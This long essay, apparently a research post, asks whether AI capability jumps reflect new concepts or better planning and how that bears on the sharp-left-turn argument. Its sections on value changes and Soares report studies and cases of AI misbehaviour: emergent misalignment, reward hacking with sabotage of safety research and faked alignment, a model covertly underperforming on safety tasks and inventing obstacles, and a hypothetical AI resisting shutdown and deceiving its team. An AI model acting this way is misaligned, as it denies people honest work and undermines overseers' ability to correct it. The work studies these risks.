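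The average is about 76 percent for the RL-trained models and 11 percent for the others. The others include QwQ-32B, and the four purely distilled models among them average about 8.5 percent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use ways of reasoning it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

The directions themselves matter. In two of the RL pairs, choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent. Replacing the learned directions with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model.

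However, the hybrid depends on the reasoning model to determine where to steer and in which direction, and the network that sets the steering strength was trained on the reasoning model's text. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the reasoning model could not be passing on the answers, because the hybrid steers only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens in the RL pairs. There is no sign that it is passing them on, but the small number of steered tokens doesn't rule it out. A choice among 15 categories can carry almost 4 bits, so 50 steered tokens could carry nearly 200 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only 10.

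A more serious difficulty for the distinction between concepts and skill is that knowing when to check a result may itself require a new concept. A model that checks a step because it looks suspicious must be able to tell suspicious steps from sound ones. If RL created that concept, it would be in the reasoning model's half of the hybrid and would appear in the experiment as better timing.

On competition problems, recovery also falls to about half for the two larger RL-trained models, so steering leaves much of their improvement unexplained. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that recovery may be low for the distilled models only because their method failed to find good directions. The comparison between RL-trained and distilled models is also imperfect, since all four RL-trained models come from one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all four distilled models learned from DeepSeek-R1.

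### New behaviour from old features

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, investigated what makes one of the same distilled models, the version of Llama with 8 billion weights, backtrack, often with a word such as "Wait". They ran the distilled model's reasoning through the original base model and compared the base model's activity shortly before each backtracking step with its average activity.

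The base model already contained a direction that made the distilled model backtrack more when added to the distilled model's activity. Adding it to the base model's activity had no such effect. The direction did not simply make the word "wait" more likely. Distillation seems to have connected an existing direction to a new behaviour.

Ward and colleagues' result could explain why Venhoff and colleagues recovered nothing for this pair. If the base model has the feature but nothing that turns it into backtracking, steering along that feature will not help. Distillation may therefore teach new ways of reasoning without adding the concepts behind them. But Ward and colleagues tested only one model and found that the direction was often active when the model did not backtrack, so it can be only part of the explanation.

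Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, trained probes to predict a model's answer from its internal activity before it started writing. They tested seven related models, including base, distilled and RL-trained ones. On one version of a logic puzzle, the largest gain in accuracy over the base model was 33.2 percentage points for written answers but only 1.6 points for the probes. On competition mathematics, the largest gains were 49 to 54 points for written answers and 11 to 12 points for the probes.

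Most of the improvement therefore appears while the model reasons. In further experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that it came mainly from the meaning of the reasoning text. Extra computation alone did not produce it, and differences between the models' weights mattered little. So even before this training, a model seems able to understand good reasoning that it would rarely write itself. We would expect this if training mostly improved planning, although a probe for the final answer could miss new concepts that the model uses along the way.

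### Faster progress in pretraining

Pretraining is the most obvious source of new concepts, because the model has to learn whatever distinctions help it predict an enormous variety of text. Developers measure its progress by the loss,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | the tokens before it),

where N is the number of tokens in a test text. The loss falls when the model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well a pretrained model can compress text, and points out that later RL doesn't affect it.

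In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. This means the typical probability the models gave to the correct token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent.

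Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, so most of the progress must have come from reasoning and other training after pretraining. This fits the evidence that RL mainly improves how models use the abilities they already have. Since GPT-5.3, the base models have been improving quickly too.

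According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample for this measurement is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Some of the models also split text into tokens differently, which can affect the loss. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) accepts the jump but thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, the fast pace may not last, but the newer base models are still much better at prediction.

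A model can get better at prediction without gaining better concepts. It might better predict where programmers put locks in code because it understands race conditions, or because it has memorised more of the usual patterns. It might also predict a result better by doing more of the calculation with concepts it already had. The test sample is all code, so it provides little evidence about concepts that matter for values, such as harm or consent.

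Still, such a large improvement in prediction probably involved some new distinctions. Researchers could look for them by training a single dictionary of features on base models from before and after February 2026, much as Du and colleagues did for RL. Features that only the later models used would be candidates for new concepts. If there are many such features, conceptual jumps could matter more for the models of 2026 than for the first reasoning models, which gained mostly from training after pretraining.

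### When training changes the values themselves

When a model behaves worse after becoming more capable, the training may have changed its values directly, just as fine-tuning can change its opinions.

Training can change a model's behavior well outside the trained task without making the model more capable. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The trained model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selection of open-ended questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did.

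When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but did not become broadly misaligned. What it learned about its own character apparently depended on why it was writing the code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI later traced much of the effect to features that already existed in the model. One of these features is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Training on bad advice or insecure code made it more active, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. The training had changed the model's values but probably left its concept of a villain much the same.

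RL can have a similar effect. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, trained a model on real coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. After learning to cheat, it also tried to sabotage safety research and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. The model's skills were nearly the same in both cases, so the difference in values can't be due to a jump in capability.

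The causes are harder to separate in a case that OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles during safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks with different descriptions. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research, but only about 10 percent when OpenAI described it as safety research. The model did not tell the user it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference between the two descriptions.

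The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. The gap between the two kinds of task grew during RL, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

If a model starts quietly doing poor work on research that could do harm, a conceptual change could explain it. The model may have learned to recognise such research as harmful, so that an older disposition to avoid harm now applied to it. Better planning could also explain the behaviour, if the model was always disposed to avoid such research but only later became able to plan a way to do so. Or RL may have rewarded hiding problems from users in other tasks, which would have changed the model's disposition to be honest.

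OpenAI could test these explanations on a checkpoint from before the gap appeared. If the checkpoint also underperformed when given much longer to reason, planning would be the likely cause. If it didn't, researchers could train probes to see whether only the later model distinguishes harmful research from other research. They could also repeat the RL from that checkpoint on the same tasks, with stricter penalties for hiding problems. If the retrained model became just as capable but no longer underperformed in secret, the original rewards would be the most likely cause.

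## New concepts or stronger search in AI mathematics

Outside researchers can read the proofs that frontier models produce, though they can't retrain or probe those models as they can small open ones. In 2026 AI systems settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and specialists have since explained how several of the proofs work. Their explanations offer some evidence on whether frontier models form new concepts or search better with the ones they have.

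AI mathematics gives indirect evidence of new concepts, because a reasoner that doesn't already know everything its concepts imply can reach a startling theorem using only familiar ones. To judge a proof, we have to identify what it contains that earlier mathematicians didn't have or didn't think to use.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. In a grid with spacing 1, each point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances, giving about eight pairs per point. Replacing 65 with numbers that have more suitable prime factors gives more neighbours, and the total number of pairs reaches n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. The extra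 exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so in every arrangement.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances, for a fixed ε above zero. The proof uses algebraic number theory. The grid point (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi, and these numbers have their own primes and factorisations. They belong to a number field, which is formed by adding the solutions of a polynomial equation to the ordinary fractions. This field has degree 2. Erdős used more and more primes in this one field, while the model used a fixed set of primes and fields of higher and higher degree.

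A simplified version of the proof by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, shows why this works. A suitable field of degree 2f gives a set of points in the plane with

number of points ≤ (9R²/δ²)^f,

number of unit distances ≥ ½ × (πuR²/(4vδ²))^f.

Here

- R is the size of the region from which the points come,
- δ is a minimum spacing,
- v measures how stretched the underlying lattice is,
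- u^f is a lower bound on the number of available steps of length one.

If u is greater than 36v/π, the second bracket is larger than the first. Since both are raised to the power f, the number of unit distances then grows like a fixed power, greater than 1, of the number of points. The hard part is finding an infinite sequence of fields in which f grows while u, v and δ stay the same. Number theorists have known how to build such sequences since the 1960s. The exponent is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in this version, but any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture.

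The new step was to let the degree of the field grow. According to Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the remarks, specialists had missed it because the natural generalisation of the grid gives Erdős's bound again in any single field, so nothing suggests that a different field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree and failed. He had also thought of increasing the degree, but considered it a daunting approach that often doesn't work out.

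Mathematicians disagree about how original the model was. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who studied the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. But Arul Shankar credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". Shankar read the model's written reasoning and saw it go quickly through constructions from many parts of mathematics, then become methodical once it reached the crucial idea.

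These judgements are compatible. The reasoning Shankar describes looks like a broad search by a model that could recognise promising branches. That takes skill, and perhaps originality, but it doesn't require a concept the model didn't already have.

### Gowers on hints and counterexamples

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hint is k bits long and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without the hint could try all 2^k possible hints. Ten more bits make the search about a thousand times longer.

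For the unit distance problem, Gowers lists three hints: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. An expert might need more, but the total seems short. Gowers guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof for a related Erdős problem would need a much longer hint, since it brought several unexpected tools into geometry. A new definition would probably need a long hint too, because the hint would have to describe it to somebody who had never seen it.

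In August, after OpenAI announced ten more results, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that the models' most famous results were almost all examples or counterexamples. They included the unit distance result, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and the first construction of a "non-sofic" group, a long-sought object in algebra.

Gowers doubts that counterexamples are special in themselves, since nearly all mathematical research involves looking for something, such as a stronger statement that is easier to prove by induction. The more likely explanation is that language models know an enormous amount of mathematics and can make many failed attempts. This helps with methods such as testing standard examples or choosing an object at random. People may still be better at sensing which approaches are worth pursuing, an ability Gowers calls "nose". It lets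 them discard most branches of a search that would be too large even for a computer. In Gowers's experience, GPT-5.6 Pro often reduced a problem to narrower and narrower ones without making progress.

According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), GPT-5.4 Pro had already proved a conjecture about sets of whole numbers in under a page by abandoning the probabilistic approach that people had followed for 60 years. Still, the August essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) fairly concluded that no AI had developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem.

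Gowers said that a future AI proof as surprising as the 2016 solution to the cap-set problem would convince him that models had overcome the remaining hurdle. The problem is to find how many cards one can lay out without a winning triple in a version of the card game Set with many more attributes. Mathematicians solved it by a method that Gowers had never thought of trying, and others rushed to find out what else the method could do.

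### The local smoothing conjecture

The pattern of counterexamples did not last. In October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 of them, or 21 percent, as counterexamples. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, so the model wasn't succeeding by brute force on any one problem. But it had tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on roughly 9 percent, so its success came partly from trying many.

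Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. A wave that starts spread around a sphere can focus near the centre and briefly become very large. The conjecture limits how large such a wave can be on average over a period of time. It implies several other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension.

*OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (Wang, 2026) explains the argument to specialists. A common earlier method, induction on scales, moves from one scale to the next through a chain of inequalities, each of which may lose information about how waves cancel. OpenAI's proof instead adds the filtered waves before squaring them, which keeps the effects of interference in the calculation. The result is part of a matrix that obeys a conservation law. The proof then combines this matrix with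 the solution of a Monge–Ampère equation, a type of equation well known in geometry. This version of the equation uses quaternions, a four-dimensional extension of the complex numbers.

Wang traces the mechanism to an inequality by the mathematician Denis Serre. If A is a field of positive matrices on a convex region of n-dimensional space, and it obeys a conservation law of this kind, then

∫ (det A)^(1/(n−1)) dx ≤ C × (total flow through the boundary)^(n/(n−1)),

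where C depends only on n. Suppose A is a number μ times the identity matrix. Then det A = μⁿ, and the left side is the integral of μ^(n/(n−1)). In the wave proof, μ measures the square of the filtered wave, so this becomes the wave's size to the power 2n/(n − 1). That is exactly the critical exponent in the conjecture, 4 in two dimensions and 3 in three. In three dimensions, the earlier methods Wang describes had got down only to 10/3.

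Many of the tools used in OpenAI's proof already existed. *The Dirichlet problem for quaternionic Monge–Ampère equations on flat quaternionic quotients* (2026) generalises a theorem that the proof relies on, using a simple adaptation of a technique from a doctoral thesis. The new part seems to be a conserved quantity that makes these tools applicable to waves. Wang calls the approach the "coherent energy" method.

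This is the strongest candidate for a new concept among the results described here. It supports a general proof, and it was unfamiliar enough to harmonic analysts that Wang wrote an introduction for them. It partly meets Gowers's test, but it will need to solve other problems before it can fairly be compared with the cap-set method.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), proposed in 1999, the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with n. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis in October with an AI-generated algorithm.

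*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) describes a recursive construction. Each level squares the number of nodes in the structure it uses and reduces the relevant exponent by a constant factor. Repeating this gives a running time of 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), which eventually beats every exponential. The improvement grows so slowly that, with a reduction from one of the original refutations, algorithms of this type could not beat existing ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

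The algorithm's main novelty appears to be an improvement that can be repeated without limit. Computer scientists could already describe a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, but most believed that none existed. So they had to change a belief, as the French doctors in Panama did about yellow fever. But the recursion has other uses, and the same paper adapts it to count the assignments that satisfy exactly j conditions, for every j.

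Researchers have also kept most of the framework that depended on ETH. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) turned to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 and proved it equivalent to a weaker form of ETH, under which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this hypothesis, which supports the usual method of showing that other problems are hard.

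### The Riemann hypothesis

In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it has deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Claude's attempts to write it out for human readers came to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge did not publish them.

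The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years, which suggests that it combines a vast number of existing theories. Alpöge's expertise also guided Claude through many attempts, so the direction didn't come from the model alone. But a proof this long could contain important definitions that nobody has noticed yet. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the proof massively, and they may find those definitions as they do.

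De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can understand and share. That may be a good standard for mathematics as a human activity, but it's a poor test of what a model has learned, because a model could reason with a concept it has never managed to explain.

### When a definition is a new concept

A new mathematical definition doesn't change which possible worlds an agent can tell apart, so it's more useful to ask what the definition lets people do. According to Physics World, a good framework turns up naturally in several branches of mathematics, and other mathematicians adopt it.

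A good definition also makes proofs shorter. Suppose a mathematician builds 20 layers of definitions on top of a basic term, and each layer uses the one below it twice. Writing out the top definition in full produces 2²⁰, or about a million, copies of the basic term. A reasoner without the definitions could in principle write the same proof, but would be very unlikely to find it.

Lean code makes it possible to measure whether a proof relies on new concepts. Researchers could list the definitions in the Riemann proof that are missing from Lean's standard library, then check how much longer the proof becomes without each one. Some would just be bookkeeping for a single argument. A definition would be more likely to count as a new concept if it also shortened proofs of unrelated theorems, particularly if the model started using it in those proofs without being told to.

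A link between two areas of mathematics is a borderline case, because each area already has its own vocabulary. For example, existing terms were enough to say that the points in an arrangement come from fields of growing degree. But a link can change which ideas people consider relevant, and that seems to be the main difference between AlphaZero's chess and human chess. A link can also spread to other problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), four mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures, about sums and products of real numbers.

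The answer also depends on whether the question is about geometers' concepts or the model's. Geometers who knew little algebraic number theory gained a new way of describing sets of points. The model's training data probably covered both subjects, so the model more likely found the link through successful search than by forming a new concept.

### Why values are different

Even a clear case of concept formation in mathematics would be weak evidence about concepts such as harm or consent. Developers can automatically reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts, and a badly chosen definition soon makes a proof fail or become unmanageable. No such checker can detect that a model is wrong about what counts as consent. The models that METR tested in November also did worse on tasks that call for judgement.

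When mathematicians replace a definition, they can often prove that the new one covers the same cases as the old, or find exactly where the two differ. An agent that adopts a new concept of a patient's wellbeing cannot prove which of its new categories matches the old one. Two translations may fit all its observations equally well and still lead to opposite goals, as with the lamp in the sealed box.

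## Whether sharp-left-turn arguments run the two together

In 2022 Soares illustrated the sharp left turn with an imaginary team called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and other simulations. The systems pursue objectives that the team describes in English, allow certain characters to remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as well as any other kind. The team concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes far more capable outside its training environments, but it also starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives the team when that is useful.

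Soares doesn't specify whether this system has formed new concepts or become better at planning with its old ones. If the argument works for only one kind of jump, evidence about the other kind is irrelevant to it. If it works for both, the two kinds may still need different tests and remedies.

### The argument in steps

Soares presents the argument informally, but it has roughly these steps:

1. At some point, an AI's capabilities will generalise far beyond its training, to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology.
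2. This will take the AI beyond the conditions in which it acquired its values.
3. Nothing pulls its values towards what the designers intended as strongly as the world pulls its thinking towards what works.
4. So its alignment will fail while its capabilities carry on working.

The jump doesn't require an AI to improve its own code. Soares points out that people are far more capable than other animals, even though they don't understand or control their own minds well enough to redesign them.

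An AI could gain far-reaching capabilities through planning alone, mastering new fields by combining familiar concepts into longer and better plans, much as the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture drew on number theory from the 1960s. The capabilities could also come from new concepts, and Soares's own example favours this explanation. Humans reached the moon although evolution never selected for rocket engineering, and an Ice Age hunter could hardly have planned the trip using only concepts like spears, herds and seasons, even with unlimited patience.

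Better planning or skill would give the AI new outcomes to rank, and new concepts would give it new terms to rank them in. Either change would take the AI beyond the conditions in which it acquired its values. The evidence is better for planning. Longer reasoning alone made GPT-5 mini fool its checker more often, but no experiment has isolated the effect of new concepts on a learned value.

Soares supports the claim that nothing comparable pulls values into place by describing good thinking as an "attractor well". In his picture, many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about "how to think in accurate and useful ways", just as many heaps of apples obey the same arithmetic. But the well leaves the AI's goals open, and no similar well pulls them towards the designers' goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the same year that reality "hits back" at a wrong prediction, but not at a goal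 that fits the training tests and goes wrong elsewhere.

Accuracy mostly concerns the world model and usefulness mostly concerns planning, so Soares's phrase covers both kinds of gain, but they affect values differently. Better planning lets the AI reach new outcomes, and nothing corrects its values on those. It also gives the AI stronger instrumental reasons to stay switched on, which Soares expects to override a trained habit of accepting shutdown. When the AI forms new concepts, nothing determines which of them its old values should apply to.

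However, a strong pull towards accurate concepts would partly protect values, because the same pull has already brought people at least part of the way to those concepts. If every capable mind ends up with much the same concepts, as Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, then the pull that makes a conceptual leap likely also makes an ontological crisis less likely. Soares could reply that people have not come very far, so a more capable AI might abandon their concepts.

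The planning version does not have this difficulty, because an AI can have an excellent concept of pain and still be disposed to pursue something else.

### Why flawed values might not correct themselves

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, defends in more detail the claim that nothing pushes a model's values towards the right ones. Suppose a model has learned from a quirk in its training data that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. When the model uses this rule to design a suspension bridge, its simulated bridge performs badly in a storm. Because its goal is a bridge that stands, the model looks for the error and corrects it without a trainer having to intervene.

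Suppose the training was meant to make the model value niceness, but the raters sometimes gave higher scores to flattery. The model ends up valuing things that seem nice, and also likes to make people psychologically dependent on it. If it notices this about itself, it has no external test, like whether a bridge stands up, to show which of its desires is the mistake. It will use its current values, including the flawed ones, to decide whether to drop the flattery, drop the niceness, or merge them into a new trait that resembles neither.

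The essay also argues that training would often select against the intended values. A model that cared about doing good might spend time wondering whether its ten-millionth calculus problem was worth solving, and would score slightly worse than a model that simply solved it. General skill, in contrast, lowers training error on almost any task, even one the developers set up badly.

Most of this supports the planning reading, because the flaw exists before the jump and greater capability gives it more scope. The exception is the model that merges niceness and flattery into a new trait, because it has changed the concepts it uses to understand its own desires. Nobody knows how often a model would do this.

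The defence is weaker if one of the model's values refers to something outside the model. A model whose goal is to do what its trainers meant can ask them, and their answers can correct it, a little like the collapsing bridge. The essay accepts this but replies that the trainers must first instil that goal cleanly enough for it to override the model's other values.

### What would count as evidence

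Current models provide some evidence on both sides. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. By contrast, *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) finds that when requests change in form but not in meaning, models keep much of their competence but get worse at refusing harmful requests, resisting pressure from users and avoiding stereotypes.

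Soares said in advance that an AI's good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. Chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he argues that a chimp with enhanced intelligence would be no more likely to give up its hunger drive once it understood evolution. He concedes that this makes his argument inconvenient to test, since people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might an AI that passed certain capability thresholds, which he can't specify, without a sharp left turn.

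Separating the two kinds of jump makes the argument easier to test. If an existing model still behaves well when developers give it far more search, that is evidence against the planning version of the argument, at least for that model and that amount of search, but much weaker evidence against the conceptual version.

### How others describe the jump

Researchers at DeepMind later broke the argument into three claims: capabilities will generalise to many domains, alignment methods that used to work will fail, and people won't be able to intervene in time. They described the jump as a rapid rise in capabilities and listed planning and world modelling together as examples.

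They also suggest mechanisms for both kinds of gain. An AI's planning might improve because it has built up enough notes to sustain much longer chains of thought. Or it might come to understand its place in the world, including how its developers train and use it. This would change its world model first, but its planning would improve at once because it could use its existing skills to influence its own situation. They think a jump could be sudden if a single missing skill had been holding back many others that were improving smoothly.

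In a reply to Soares, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, argued that talking about a capabilities well is not much use until somebody describes the thinking that goes on inside it and explains why particular alignment methods would fail there. The centre instead writes down models of how capabilities might generalise and asks whether a proposed alignment method would generalise with them. In one model, the AI has a causal picture of the world that stays accurate in unfamiliar conditions. In another, it reasons from true premises through longer chains of deduction. In a third, it keeps learning by trial and error after its release.

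The request for detail is reasonable, and these three models already separate much of what Soares combines. Longer deduction is a planning gain. A causal picture that holds up in new conditions may well need new concepts, and trial and error could produce both kinds of gain. A defender of Soares might say that stating the problem precisely is the hard part. For any version of the argument, though, a critic can still ask whether the AI's concepts have changed.

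### Generating, selecting and accumulating

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that science, evolution and individual learning all make progress through the same mechanism. It is a loop that generates new ideas or variations, selects the ones that work, and accumulates them so that later ideas can build on earlier ones. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them any new data.

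Selection can use outside evidence, such as an experiment or a program that checks proofs. It can also use what Byrnes calls discernment, a feel for whether ideas make sense and fit together. People developed most of mathematics without automatic proof checkers, and discernment is even more important in moral philosophy, business or military strategy, where nothing can check an answer perfectly. Scientists also use it to decide which experiments are worth doing.

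Byrnes thinks humans have the whole loop and chimps don't. An AI that ran it without supervision would, in Byrnes's words, be "repeatedly changing its ontology, ideas, and available options". A changed ontology is a conceptual change, and new options are new plans to choose from. Byrnes puts them together because the same process produces both. For example, a mathematician tries many approaches to a problem, keeps a definition that proves useful, and then needs less searching to solve the next one.

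How closely the two gains are tied depends on what the loop accumulates. An AI that only keeps notes on which plans worked can become a much better planner with the concepts it already has. If it also updates its own weights, it can change those concepts.

### Do AI systems now have the loop?

When Byrnes's post appeared, publicly available models did not have the full loop to any significant degree. They could generate ideas and often judge them sensibly, but they had no good way to keep the results. A person can permanently drop a belief after realising it is wrong, whereas a model's correction lasted only for that conversation unless its developers trained it in. Byrnes also noted that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself, but acknowledged that this might already be out of date.

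The proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows that the remark about mathematics is now out of date. Byrnes had expected mathematics to be relatively easy for AI because a proof checker can do the selecting.

The claim about accumulation also needs qualifying. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that edits its own weights, keeps only the edits that work, and improves over eight sessions. This is a small version of the whole loop, with the results stored in the network. But eight sessions of improvement are far from open-ended progress, and a better score doesn't show that the model has formed new concepts.

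AI researchers have disagreed about how hard it will be to achieve continual learning, meaning learning that goes on after release. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it might be easier than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes leaves open whether repeatedly collecting data and retraining a language model could work, but says the learning would then come from the code that runs the retraining, not from the model's having imitated people.

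Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field mostly treats continual learning as context management, or choosing what text to put in front of the model. That approach seems more likely to improve a model's planning than to change its concepts, because the models that Lepori and colleagues tested struggled to apply what they had learned from a prompt to other tasks.

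### Genetic fitness and contraception

Soares's main evidence is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success at passing on copies of their genes, including through relatives. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, which served their fitness even though none of them could have understood the concept. Their descendants understand it but haven't made it their goal. They invented condoms and would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

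Byrnes retells this as a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests them in Africa, is satisfied, and returns today to find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Byrnes notes that some methods of contraception already existed in her test environment, and that nobody there had a concept of genetic fitness.

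These details support the planning reading. People gained the concept of fitness, but it did not change or replace their old desires. When people desire sex, they still want the same thing they did before anyone knew about genes, but they can now satisfy that desire much more reliably without having children. Their old desires were proxies for fitness that stopped working well when people had more options.

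New concepts still played a part, since nobody could have designed the contraceptive pill without knowing about hormones and ovulation. In terms of V(M(p)), biology improved M, so people could recognise plans they could not have recognised before, but they still ranked those plans by the same V. A conceptual jump can therefore damage alignment in the same way as a planning jump, by adding options while values stay the same, which is different from an ontological crisis.

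The analogy to human evolution provides little evidence about ontological crises, because evolution had no way to attach a desire to a concept such as "genetic fitness". A reader of Byrnes's post adds that DNA can hold only a limited amount of information, so it has to specify rewards in terms of simple sensory signals. A liking for sweetness doesn't have to be redefined when a person's theory of food changes. Language models are different, because what they learn about honesty or harm seems to depend on concepts they acquired from text. This could make their values sturdier than human drives, if the concepts improve as the model does, or more vulnerable, if the concepts shift, and the analogy provides no evidence about which will happen.

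Ev has more of a conceptual problem than the humans she designed do. Suppose doctors one day replace human DNA with a synthetic molecule that resists cancer. Byrnes points out that Ev might regard this as a success or a disaster, and that she would have designed the same humans either way. Her goal becomes ambiguous when one of her categories splits in two. AI developers could likewise be unsure how their own instructions apply to something their system has invented.

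People also disagree about how badly Ev has failed. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that evolution did fairly well. Humans are not extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may settle the universe. But birth rates in most countries are well below replacement level, and hardly anybody pays for the chance to be a sperm donor. Both sides could accept that the proxies have diverged from fitness to some extent. The planning reading needs only that, while Soares's conclusion that alignment fails requires much more.

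### Did humans leap for a reason that doesn't apply to AI?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the analogy between human evolution and AI training fails because, in most species, everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Once culture let humans pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, their knowledge could grow about 100,000 times as fast as evolution had improved their genes.

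AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, so they don't waste learning in this way and have no comparable reserve to release. Pope says that to repeat evolution's leap, a developer would have to build a learner inside the training process, give it about a billion times as much optimisation power as the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

Pope also denies that the human case shows values failing to generalise, because nobody alive today learned their values on the ancient savannah and then moved to a city. Ancestral and modern people are more like two models of the same design trained on different data, so it is not surprising that they behave differently.

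The argument about wasted learning is a strong objection to the idea that AI progress must be as sudden as the human leap, but it mainly concerns the accumulation of knowledge. Developers can suddenly increase how much a model searches by letting it think for longer, so its planning could jump even if no earlier learning had been wasted.

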